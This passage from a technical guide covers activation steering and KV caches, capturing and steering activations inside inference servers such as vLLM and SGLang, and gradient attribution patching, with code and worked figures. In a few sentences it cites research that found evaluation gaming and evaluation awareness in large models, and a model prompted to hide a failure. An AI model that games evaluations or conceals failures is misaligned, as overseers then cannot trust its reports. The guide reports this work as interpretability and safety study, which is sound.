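| 3 | 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 |

The number of steered positions grows with the text when the cache is on, but stays at one when it is off. Both versions generate the same first token, so a one-token test wouldn't reveal the difference.

In the second example, the hook steers every position it receives, but the researcher switches it off or on before pass 3.

| Setting | Steered positions at pass 3, with cache | Without cache |
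|---|---|---|
| On for passes 1 and 2, then off | 0–4 | None |
| Off for passes 1 and 2, then on | 5 | 0–5 |

If you change an edit partway through generation, the cache keeps the keys and values computed under the earlier setting. Only layers after the edit hold these stale entries. If the hook acts after the last block, no layer caches anything computed from the edit, so generating with the cache gives the same result as recomputing the full sequence.

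Both behaviours are valid, but they are different experiments. To remove the old setting completely, the researcher can discard the cache and run the text so far through the model again under the new setting. Rebuilding the cache this way also helps explain an effect that continues after steering stops. If the effect is still there after the rebuild, the text the model has already written is enough to sustain it.

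In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show how long one edit can last. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write down the state of a puzzle after each move, then edited the activation at one written state without changing the printed token. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When the model wrote the whole trace itself, about 86% of continuations in the second puzzle followed the edited branch at each of the next three states. The edit could persist through the cache or through the text, because the next printed state already reflects it.

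Stale cache entries can also carry over between runs. Researchers often prefill a long prompt once and reuse its cache for several continuations. If a steering hook was active during the prefill, any baseline that reuses the cache will also be steered. Generation usually extends the cache object in place, so each continuation needs a fresh copy of the prefilled cache. Inference servers may share caches between requests, which creates the same risk.

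### Steering the prompt, the generated tokens or both

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide a failure or be dismissive of distressed users. They then steered it back towards honesty or compassion by adding a fixed vector at one layer. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

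| Positions steered | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Generated tokens only | 38 | 91 | 62 | 93 |
| Prompt and generated tokens | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |

Steering both the prompt and the generated text restores much more of the behaviour than steering only the generated text, but makes the output slightly less coherent. Part of the difference may be specific to this setup, because the harmful instruction is in the prompt and steering the prompt can weaken it.

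*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested steering on the prompt alone, which Herbster and colleagues did not, using a vector meant to make an agent act without asking first. The agent's tendency to ask fell by 0.76 standard deviations with steering at all positions and by 0.64 with steering only during prefill. Steering only during decoding had an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The paper concludes that whether the model asks or acts is determined while it processes the prompt. The result may not transfer to ordinary transformers, because this model carries some information forward in a recurrent state instead of a KV cache.

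*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that repeatedly refine a whole text instead of generating it from left to right. Here too, steering the prompt tokens produced most of the effect, while steering only the output tokens produced little or none. Caching is therefore probably not the only reason the prompt matters so much.

In an ordinary transformer, a steered prompt can affect later tokens only through attention. It could change which positions those tokens attend to (through the keys) or what they receive (through the values). *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) separated these routes for vectors that control refusal. At each decode step, the code ran the model unsteered, saved its attention weights, and ran it again with steering but with the saved weights. Fixing the weights made little difference, so the steering worked mainly through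 the values. Anyone repeating this with a KV cache needs a separate cache for each run. If the runs shared one, both would append an entry for every token, mixing steered and unsteered entries.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors specifically for a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. It reports that these vectors preserve the model's other abilities better than steering the full sequence, with 37 times less computation for the intervention. Prompt-only steering is therefore attractive when fluency matters, while steering both the prompt and the generated tokens is safer for a strong effect. Steering only the generated tokens suits experiments that must not change how the model processes the prompt. A paper should always state which positions were steered, because steering at layer 26 could give an honesty score of 38 or 75 depending on the positions.

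### How strength affects fluency

Steering vectors that work can be far larger than natural changes in activations. Shih and colleagues compared two such vectors with the difference in activations between a prompt that demonstrates a task correctly and one with scrambled examples. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median difference. They had very little effect when shrunk to the natural size.

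Making a large change to the activations at every token harms the text. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Steering every generated token raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, from 23.0 to 41.2. It also lowered the proportion of distinct word pairs from 0.91 to 0.68, a sign of repetition.

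They then limited the steering to half the tokens. Choosing them at random gave a perplexity of 30.2, while choosing those least aligned with the target gave 24.5. Their best method also takes recent tokens into account and steers token $t$ with probability

$$p_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t;\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

$e_t$ is how far the token's activation falls short of the target along the steering direction, $\bar{e}_t$ is a running average of recent shortfalls, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants set the overall rate and the weight of each term. This method gave a perplexity of 23.9. In separate tests that induced fear or sadness, using it to steer about half the tokens produced 89–92% of the full effect.

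These figures probably understate the damage from plain steering, because every condition included a repetition penalty and limits on the size of the activations. Perplexity is also a weak measure of quality, as *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) notes, and repetitive text can score well on it, so it helps to record repetition and length too. In Herbster and colleagues' compassion test, high steering strengths lengthened the answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

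### Editing the cache directly

Instead of editing the residual stream, a researcher can edit the stored keys and values. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, do this once, after the prefill, at one position in every layer:

$$K_l^* = K_l + c^k S_l^k, \qquad V_l^* = V_l + c^v S_l^v$$

To make small models reason step by step, one study computed two vectors, $S^k$ and $S^v$, from pairs of prompts. In each pair, the examples in one prompt included the reasoning, while those in the other gave only the answer. $S^k$ is the average difference in keys between the paired prompts at the last prompt token, and $S^v$ is the average difference in values.

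The prefill fills the cache and also produces the logits for the first generated token, so editing the cache afterward is too late to affect that token. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline. The model processes this token after the edit, so it can attend to the edited entry before the answer begins.

A residual edit at layer 5 changes everything that layers 6 and above compute at that position, including its keys and values. A cache edit at layer 5 does not change the same position's entry at layer 6, because the model has already computed it. Cache editing also avoids adding a new edit at every step, but later tokens still attend to the edited entry and store keys and values that reflect it. Belitsky and colleagues' claim that the method eliminates the compounding that makes residual steering unstable is therefore slightly overstated.

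The measured benefits are mixed. Answers became longer for all six of the smaller models tested, rising from 156 to 297 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on school mathematics. Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering, while residual steering took about 15. Adding one vector takes almost no arithmetic, so the extra 5 milliseconds probably come from the hook software.

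Keys seem to need gentler edits than values. In one test, the best coefficients were about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) found that editing keys damaged coherence, but editing only values could change the style while keeping the text coherent. A change to a key passes through the softmax, so it can redirect attention abruptly, while a change to a value alters the weighted sum in proportion.

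The same work shows that positions matter when joining caches. Qwen3-8B answered 84.0% of 200 questions correctly from a cache built in one pass. Joining separately built caches without correcting the positions reduced this to 78.0%, and correcting them raised it to 84.5%.

### Do cached and uncached runs diverge in fp16?

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared cached and uncached generation in fp16 on 700 mathematics problems, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B with three decoding methods and five random seeds. All 31,500 pairs of runs diverged within 128 tokens. In a separate fp32 test with 600 problems per model, no token differed. They conclude that fp16 rounding is the sole cause of the divergence and that the errors are in the KV cache.

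The fp32 test is good evidence that rounding can change tokens, but it doesn't explain the 100% figure. The paper measures the gap between the two runs' next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. In the main experiment, the average divergence was between 10.7 and 12.8. In the fp16 runs that accompany the fp32 test, it was about 0.11, and about 1.1% of tokens changed. Even if 1.1% is the chance of a change at each step, about a quarter of the 128-token runs should have had no changed tokens.

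The differences between the internal activations are also too large to come from rounding alone. At an early decode step, the cosine similarity between Mistral's cached and uncached activations was 0.015 in the first layer, so the vectors were almost perpendicular. The paper's estimate of the rounding error in a single attention calculation is 0.036%. More likely, the two runs were already processing different tokens, or the custom generation loop handled positions or masks differently in the main experiment.

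Cached runs also got more answers right in eight of nine conditions. Under greedy decoding (always choosing the top token), Mistral got 6.6% right with the cache and 2.0% without it. There is no obvious reason why rounding would favour correct answers. The statistics also overstate the certainty, because greedy decoding ignores the seed and the five greedy runs per problem are therefore repeats of the same run.

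To locate the cause, Chodavarapu and Xu copied residual activations from the cached run into the uncached one. Patching every layer at once increased the average divergence by 2.6–5.3%. But they patched only one decode step, and an uncached run recomputes everything from the tokens at the next pass. The patch therefore disappeared, just as "last position" steering does without a cache, and would have failed to repair later steps wherever the error came from. Chodavarapu and Xu acknowledge that they located the error by elimination and never patched the cache directly.

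A cleaner comparison gives both versions the same tokens. The code below generates text with the cache, then runs the finished text through the model in one pass with the same hook:

```python
seen = 0
out = model.generate(ids, do_sample=False, max_new_tokens=20,
                     return_dict_in_generate=True, output_logits=True)
seen = 0
full = model(out.sequences).logits
for t, step in enumerate(out.logits):
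    print(t, (step - full[:, ids.shape[1] - 1 + t]).abs().max().item())
```

In fp32, the differences should stay near the noise floor. If they don't, the hook probably edits different positions in the two versions.

### Beam search and sampling seeds

Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and drops the weakest at each step. The software reorders the rows of the cache to match, so row 2 may now continue the text that was in row 0. It doesn't reorder anything the hook has stored, so the hook's code must reorder values that differ between rows, such as a running average $\bar{e}_t$. A position counter doesn't need reordering because all the rows have the same length. Activations saved during decoding may belong to a candidate that the search later dropped, so the researcher needs the beam indices to find the ones that belong to the final text. If each prompt has its own steering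 vector, the code also has to repeat that vector for every beam.

When tokens are sampled, a hook that makes random choices can change the text without changing any activation. If the hook uses the same random number generator as the sampler, each choice it makes changes the random numbers used to pick later tokens, so the text can change even at a steering strength of zero. Giving the hook its own generator prevents this.

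Using the same seed for the steered and unsteered runs removes some noise at first, but once one token differs, the two runs continue from different texts, so you can't learn much about the effect of steering from a single pair of samples. It's best to debug with greedy decoding, then sample each prompt with several seeds. Average the results within each prompt before comparing conditions, because ten samples from one prompt can't be treated as ten independent prompts.

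## How do you read and change activations inside a fast inference server?

Sampling several answers to every prompt is slow with Hugging Face's `transformers`. Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which companies use to run models for many users at once, generate text much faster. They do this by rearranging the computation, which can break ordinary hooks without raising an error.

### Why researchers moved to inference servers

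*vLLM-Lens* (2026), which describes a vLLM plugin from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that `transformers` is on the order of ten times slower than vLLM. Researchers often worked around this by generating text in vLLM and then running it through `transformers` to collect activations. This means loading the model twice, and it rules out steering while vLLM generates the text.

Model size is another reason to use an inference server. The developers cite Read and colleagues (2026), who found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 (a trillion), but not in smaller models. Models this large need many GPUs, and inference servers already have code to divide the work among them.

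### Many requests in one tensor

A batch in `transformers` is a grid with one row per prompt. According to *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's walkthrough of the code as of August 2025, vLLM instead joins the tokens of all current requests into one long sequence, and its attention kernels prevent tokens from attending to other requests. Requests can join or leave between forward passes (continuous batching). vLLM also limits the number of tokens per pass, so it splits a long prompt across several passes (chunked prefill).

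Suppose one pass handles ten tokens from three requests.

| Request | What it is doing | Rows in the tensor | Positions in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generating a token | 0 | 20 |
| B | Processing a 5-token prompt | 1–5 | 0–4 |
| C | Processing the third 4-token piece of its prompt | 6–9 | 8–11 |

For a model of width 4,096, a hook receives a tensor of shape (10, 4096). In a `transformers` batch, `h[:, 5] = 0` zeroes token position 5, but here it zeroes entry 5 of every token's vector. `h[-1] += v` steers the last token of whichever request comes last. A single position counter, like the one in the previous section, doesn't work either, because each request needs its own count.

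When vLLM runs out of cache memory, it may discard the cache of an unfinished request and recompute it later. It then processes the tokens already generated in bulk, as if they were part of the prompt. Steering code that assumes generated tokens arrive one at a time would miss them. It's safer to identify generated tokens by comparing each token's position with the length of the prompt.

### Partial values on each GPU

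Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across GPUs. In an MLP, each GPU (or rank) computes some of the hidden units $m^{(r)}$ and multiplies them by its part of the output matrix. The full output is the sum over all $R$ ranks:

$$W_{\text{down}}\,m = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{\text{down}}^{(r)}\, m^{(r)}$$

An operation called all-reduce adds these partial results and gives every rank the total. If four ranks compute 1, −2, 3 and 0.5 for one entry, its true value is 2.5. A hook on rank 0 that runs before the all-reduce reads 1 instead, and the tensor it reads has the same shape as the total.

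Adding a steering vector $v$ can go wrong either before or after the all-reduce. If all four ranks add $v$ before it, the total contains $4v$. If only rank 0 adds $v$ after it, only the attention heads and MLP units on that GPU receive the steered activation, so the vector looks weaker than it is.

vLLM's code for Llama and similar models has a further trap. A layer returns two tensors, the output of its MLP and the residual stream from before the MLP, because vLLM combines their addition with the next normalisation. The residual stream after the layer is their sum. A hook that reads `output[0]` gets only the MLP output, and one that adds a steering vector to both tensors doubles the strength.

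### CUDA graphs replay the work without Python

A decode pass consists of many small GPU programs, and starting each one from Python takes time. vLLM therefore records the whole sequence as a CUDA graph at startup, for several batch sizes, and replays the recording later. Python hooks don't run during a replay.

A hook attached after the recording has no effect on replayed passes. If a hook is attached before the recording, its GPU operations may be recorded, with any ordinary Python numbers fixed at the values they had then. For example, if the code is `h += alpha * v` and `alpha` was a Python number equal to 0 during recording, every replay adds zero, even after the researcher sets `alpha` to 5. Keeping `alpha` in a GPU tensor and overwriting the tensor's contents avoids this, because the replay reads the tensor's current value.

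A server may also use graphs for some batch sizes and ordinary execution for others, so a hook could work during a long prefill but do nothing during decoding. The simplest fix is to start vLLM with `enforce_eager=True`, which turns the graphs off but makes generation slower.

The alternative is to make the capture part of the recording. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a library that does this with a custom GPU operation that copies the activation to a separate buffer. In the developers' own tests, with seven capture points per layer in `transformers`, the average slowdown was 3.6%, compared with 46.9% for PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for nnsight.

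Even reading an activation can slightly change a model's output. A compiler may combine several operations and keep the values between them in fp32. Capturing one of these values means writing it to memory in bf16, which rounds it. In Yu and colleagues' test on Qwen3-0.6B, capturing queries or keys changed the model's bf16 output, while capturing values or MLP activations left it bitwise identical. A baseline run should therefore capture the same activations as the steered run.

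### Prefix caching can mix two experiments

vLLM stores keys and values in blocks, by default of 16 tokens. It labels each full block with a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens, the hash of the previous block and optional items such as the ID of a fine-tuned adapter. If a later request starts with the same tokens, the hashes match and vLLM reuses the stored entries. This is on by default.

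Gordic's list doesn't include steering vectors. Suppose a 170-token prompt runs first without steering and then with it. The second run can reuse ten blocks, so the model processes only the last 10 prompt tokens and the hook steers only those. This could hide much of the effect, since Herbster and colleagues found that steering often works much better when it includes the prompt. If the steered run comes first, the unsteered baseline reuses keys and values computed with steering.

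Setting `enable_prefix_caching=False` prevents both problems. A faster option is vLLM's cache salt, an extra string that goes into the hash. If each combination of vector, strength, layer and positions has its own salt, only requests with the same intervention share cached entries.

Caching also affects experiments that only read activations. In the example, the second run produces 10 rows of prompt activations instead of 170, and code that numbers rows from 0 would label token 160 as token 0. LMCache's *Hidden states* documentation describes one solution, which is to store residual vectors under the same keys as the cache entries and retrieve them when a prefix matches.

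### How vLLM-Lens keeps track of requests

vLLM-Lens finds each request's tokens by reading records that vLLM prepares for every pass. `query_start_loc` lists the boundaries between requests, and `req_ids` lists the requests in order. For the ten-token pass above, these would be [0, 1, 6, 10] and [A, B, C]. In simplified form, the steering hook does the following:

```python
for i, req in enumerate(req_ids):
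    start, end = query_start_loc[i], query_start_loc[i + 1]
    if req in vectors:
        h[start:end] += vectors[req]
```

The researcher attaches the instructions to each request. According to the package page for Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a steering vector comes with a list of layers, a strength and, if needed, a list of token positions:

```python
extra_args = {
    "output_residual_stream": [20],
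    "apply_steering_vectors": [SteeringVector(
        activations=v, layer_indices=[15],
        scale=2.0, position_indices=[7])],
}
```

One batch can contain a steered request, a request that only returns activations and an ordinary request. Steering runs on every tensor-parallel rank so that all parts of the next layer receive the steered activations. Capture runs only on rank 0 because the residual stream is identical on all ranks after the all-reduce.

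The plugin moves captured activations to CPU memory, compresses them losslessly and returns them when the request finishes. vLLM's scheduler often runs past the point where an answer stops, so hooks can receive tokens that never appear in the output. The plugin removes the surplus rows for these tokens at the end.

### What the vLLM-Lens benchmark measured

The developers compared vLLM-Lens's speed with that of other tools by generating 1,000 completions to prompts from the Alpaca dataset with OPT-30B, a model Meta released in 2022, and saving one layer's residual stream at every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than plain `transformers`, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM when vLLM saved no activations.

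The comparison used default settings. For the tools built on `transformers`, the developers started with a batch size of 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory. They warn that they had optimised vLLM-Lens on the same cluster, which may favour it. They also expect vLLM-Lens to have a bigger advantage when requests in one batch need different operations, but they didn't benchmark this. The figure for TransformerLens is weak evidence about small models, where memory limits the batch size less.

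The nnsight figure is out of date. It is for version 0.6.3, and the developers already knew of a faster version in preparation. In a provisional test, that version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The current release, nnsight 0.8.4, includes a vLLM runtime, but its package page doesn't mention the speed-up or give timings. Anyone choosing between the two should time the current versions on their own task.

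vLLM-Lens also works across several machines. Running three lie-detection probes on 371 samples took 4 minutes 26 seconds with Kimi K2.5 on 16 H100 GPUs, and 1 minute 58 seconds with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two.

### vLLM-Hook, interp-engine and vLLM's own extraction

IBM's vLLM-Hook plugin reads a configuration file that lists what to capture or steer. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports that a steering example with Phi-3-mini took 2.7 seconds with the plugin and 25.1 seconds in `transformers`. But when Yu and colleagues used the plugin's original version to save every layer's hidden states, it was much slower than plain vLLM. At one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152–252 milliseconds, compared with 12–34 for plain vLLM.

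Both sets of measurements come from developers of competing tools, but they don't contradict each other. Steering leaves the data on the GPU, whereas each hook in Yu and colleagues' test paused the model to copy an activation to the CPU.

In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) replace that design with one that, by default, records the plugin's operations in the CUDA graphs and captures activations into fixed buffers. They claim a small decoding overhead. The plugin's three components capture hidden states, capture queries and keys, and steer the model. The plugin can also recompute the attention patterns of chosen heads from the saved queries and keys, so a researcher can read patterns that fused attention never stores. This doesn't let the researcher edit a pattern during the run.

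interp-engine, released in August 2026, covers more of the model. It comes from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, and also runs on vLLM by default. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, lists 34 hook points with the same names across architectures, for both reading and writing. Lin says that one analysis of DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished about 7 times faster than in `transformers`, and claims over 40 times the throughput for large models like it. Both are the developer's own figures.

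vLLM now has a built-in way to save hidden states, which suits simple collection jobs. vLLM's *extract hidden states* documentation describes a file per request that contains the token IDs and a tensor of shape (tokens, layers, width). It also instructs users to turn chunked prefill off, although the vLLM project's blog post on the feature lists chunked prefill among the things its design supports. The documentation is the safer guide. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the developers of DMI-Lib, the documented method saves prompt tokens only. To collect activations on generated text with it, a researcher can submit the finished text as a new prompt.

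### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

The interpretability company Goodfire also submitted finished text as prompts to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, as described in its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. The company wanted one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would take 347 days.

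Goodfire modified SGLang and ran only prefill, which is much faster per token than decoding. CUDA graphs mainly speed up decoding, so the engineers left out support for them and avoided the replay problem.

Each copy of the model ran on 8 GPUs. Goodfire captured the residual stream after the MLP's contribution had been added and the GPUs had combined their partial results, so the code didn't need to assemble anything. The activations then moved from GPU to disk in several stages:

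1. The forward pass copies the activation into a staging buffer, an area of GPU memory reserved in advance. This copy is fast because the data stays on the GPU.
2. The program adds a small record to a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue that reuses its slots. The record contains a reference to the copied tensor, information about where its tokens came from, and a CUDA event that signals when the copy is complete.
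3. A separate CPU thread waits for that event and copies the tensor into pinned CPU memory, which the operating system can't move. This allows the GPU to transfer data directly while it keeps computing.
4. A writer thread separates the texts, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

The event matters because GPU work runs in the background. Without it, the CPU thread could copy the staging buffer too early and save its old contents. Those values would have the right shape and look like normal activations but belong to other tokens.

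The writer thread has to undo the server's batching. It splits each flattened tensor back into separate texts, then finds each token's position in the document by adding the chunk's starting position to the token's position within the chunk. Token 10 of a chunk that starts at 4,096, for example, is token 4,106 of the document. Each saved piece includes a sequence ID, token offsets and a chunk index, so later programs can join the pieces of a long document. SGLang's `seq_lens` field is easy to misread because it refers to different things in prefill and decode.

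The system processed 14,000 tokens per second on each 8-GPU node. With ten nodes, the job takes about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 kB per token. Goodfire then trained the autoencoder and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought as the model wrote it. The post gives examples of the steering but no measurements.

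Capturing one layer produces a modest amount of data for such a system, but capturing 224 activations of width 4,096 in bf16 produces 1.8 MB per token. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is 18 GB per second, close to what the connection between GPU and CPU can carry. Yu and colleagues found that capturing from 325 hook points during prefill, including the attention patterns, made the run take roughly seven to eight times as long.

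When the connection is full, DMI-Lib lets the user choose between slowing the model down until the data has left the GPU and keeping it running but dropping some requests from the capture. Slowing the model down is the better choice for building a dataset, because the dropped requests may differ systematically from the rest. For example, one built-in rule drops the newest requests first, so how much of a text is captured would depend on how busy the server was.

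### What these tools can't do yet

The main limitation of a fast inference server is its poor support for gradients. The server discards intermediate values as soon as the next operation has used them, but a gradient calculation needs them again. Many of the server's fast kernels also have no backward version. Ko and Chen list backpropagation to internal states among the operations that vLLM has limited support for or implements inefficiently. nnsight offers both gradients and a vLLM runtime, but they may not work together.

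These tools also give access to fewer internals than TransformerLens. vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream, and adding another site requires editing its source code. None of the tools can edit attention patterns while the model uses a fused kernel. For work on individual heads, it is usually better to find the interesting prompts on the server and then study them in a slower library.

Activation patching on the residual stream is possible even with a tool that can only add vectors. The researcher first captures the activation at the chosen position in the clean and corrupted runs, then repeats the corrupted run and adds the difference:

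$$h_{\text{corrupted}} + (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) = h_{\text{clean}}$$

In bf16 the result is slightly off because of rounding, and any option that rescales the vector has to be off.

### Checking the server against a slow reference

The best reference for checking the server is `transformers` with eager attention, run on one prompt at a time. The researcher generates text on the server with steering on, saves the token IDs, and passes those IDs through `transformers` with the same vector at the same positions. Both runs need the same tokens, as in the earlier comparison of cached and uncached generation.

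The activations won't match exactly, because batch size alone can change them slightly and two implementations may differ somewhat more. Batch-invariant kernels can remove the differences caused by the server's changing batches. A vector from the wrong request usually differs by far more than rounding could cause.

A test with one short prompt misses most of the errors in this section, so the check should recreate the conditions that cause them.

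| Test on the server | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Send twenty prompts of different lengths together, each with its own vector | Activations or vectors assigned to the wrong request |
| Send a prompt longer than the chunk limit | Missing pieces or wrong positions |
| Run one long prompt unsteered, steered and unsteered again | Cache entries from another intervention |
| Repeat the run on one GPU and on four | Partial sums, or steering with the wrong strength |
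| Change the steering strength between requests with CUDA graphs on | A hook that never runs or keeps an old value |

If the full model is too big for `transformers`, you can test most of the code on a smaller model with the same architecture. The smaller model should still run on several GPUs, or the test won't cover tensor parallelism.

Lin reports comparing interp-engine's output on more than 50 models with that of `transformers` and other interpretability engines. The comparison also uncovered several wrong outputs in the other engines. Comparing two tools on the same server is a weaker test, because both rely on the server's version of the model and would share any mistake in it. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook* page, for example, the plugin's captured activations are numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's built-in extraction. This is good evidence that the plugin reads the right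 tensors, but it doesn't test vLLM's version of the model.

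## How do you compute gradient attributions, and when can they be trusted?

Inference servers support gradients poorly, so experiments that need them usually run in `transformers` or TransformerLens. Researchers in this field most often use gradients to estimate the results of many patching experiments at once. Exact patching takes one forward pass per site, which is impractical for small components because there are so many of them. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates the effect at every site from a single backward pass. The estimate can be far off even when the code is correct, and in some models the gradient itself is unreliable.

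### Attribution patching follows the tangent

Let $M(a)$ be the metric, such as a logit difference, when one site has activation $a$ and everything before and beside it is as in the corrupted run. Exact patching measures $\Delta = M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}})$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces $M$ with its tangent at the corrupted activation:

$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx M(a_{\text{corr}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

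The estimated effect is therefore

$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

In the earlier worked example, the baselines were 3 and −3, and exact patching raised the logit difference by 4.5, a share of 0.75. Suppose the activation has only three entries, which differ between the runs by (2, −1, 0.5), and the gradient is (2, 0.5, 1). The estimated increase is 4 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, a share of 0.67.

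One backward pass gives the gradient at every site, so the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many sites there are. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. For a 33-token prompt in GPT-2 small, exact patching needs 396 patched runs to cover the residual stream at every layer and position, and 4,752 to cover every head at every position. To estimate the effect of noising instead of denoising, researchers can swap the two prompts' roles and take the gradient on the clean run, as Kramár and colleagues do.

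### The code, and the mistakes it hides

```python
acts = {}

def save(name):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        if h.requires_grad:
            h.retain_grad()
        acts[name] = h
    return hook

# attach save(name) to each module of interest, then:
with torch.no_grad():
    model(clean_ids)
clean = dict(acts)

logits = model(corrupted_ids).logits[:, -1]
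metric = logits[rows, john] - logits[rows, mary]
metric.sum().backward()

scores = {name: ((clean[name] - h.detach()) * h.grad).sum(dim=-1)
          for name, h in acts.items()}
```

The corrupted run needs gradients enabled so that PyTorch records the graph of operations for the backward pass. PyTorch discards the gradients of intermediate tensors by default, so you also need to call `retain_grad()` to keep them. Forgetting either step leaves `h.grad` empty and stops the program, but the program will still run with the following mistakes.

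**In-place edits.** Some model code updates the residual stream with a line like `h += mlp_out`. A tensor saved before that line is the same object, so it ends up holding a later value of the residual stream. PyTorch raises an error only if the backward pass uses the overwritten values, and addition doesn't use them. Saving `h` and returning `h.clone()` to the model avoids the problem.

A stray `detach()` call cuts a tensor out of the computation graph. If a hook detaches the whole residual stream, earlier layers get no gradient and the program fails. If it detaches only one MLP's output, gradients still reach earlier layers through the residual stream, but without the part that passes through that MLP. Converting a tensor to NumPy and back has the same effect.

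The sum in gradient attribution should run over the width of the activation, leaving one score per prompt and position. For head outputs of shape (batch, position, head, head width), it should cover only the last dimension. Taking absolute values before this sum is wrong because the entries of one vector can legitimately cancel (in the example, it would give 5 instead of 4). Taking them after the sum but before averaging over prompts is reasonable, and Kramár and colleagues do this so that positive and negative effects on different prompts don't cancel.

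**Averaging the metric over a batch shrinks every score.** With `metric.mean()`, the scores from a batch of 32 are 32 times too small, but the heat map looks the same apart from its scale. Summing the metric gives each prompt its correct gradient, because prompts in a batch don't affect each other.

To get gradients for two metrics, a researcher can call `backward(retain_graph=True)` on the first and `backward()` on the second. PyTorch adds the second gradient to the first unless the code clears `h.grad` in between.

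### Saturation: an estimate of 0.03 for an effect of 0.995

The tangent approximates the curve poorly when the curve is flat at the starting point and steep further on. Attention has this shape. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, of that key's attention score.

Suppose $x$ goes from −6 in the corrupted run to 6 in the clean one, and the metric is the attention weight itself. The weight rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, a change of 0.995. But the slope at −6 is only 0.00247, so the estimate is $12 \times 0.00247 = 0.03$. Starting from the clean run doesn't help, because the curve is just as flat at 6.

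Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path between the two activations. With $S$ steps, $\delta = a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}$ and midpoints, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}} = \delta \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla M\Big(a_{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{s - 1/2}{S}\,\delta\Big)$$

With four steps, the midpoints are −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, where the slopes are 0.011, 0.149, 0.149 and 0.011. The average slope is 0.080, and $12 \times 0.080 = 0.96$.

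The tangent can also overshoot when the curve flattens out. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied attribution patching to edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. The estimates were on average about twice the exact effects and correlated weakly with them ($R^2 = 0.27$). For the outlier the paper examined, the metric followed a concave curve, so the tangent at the starting point rose faster than the curve.

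### AtP\* repairs attention and cancellation

AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, makes two changes to attribution patching. The first deals with saturated attention. For each query and key, the code patches it, recomputes the softmax, and multiplies the resulting change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the sigmoid example, it would use the true change of 0.995 and approximate only the later steps. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

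The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the total comes out at 0.01 and the neuron drops far down the ranking. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates, so the two parts no longer cancel in every estimate. This needs one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the computation.

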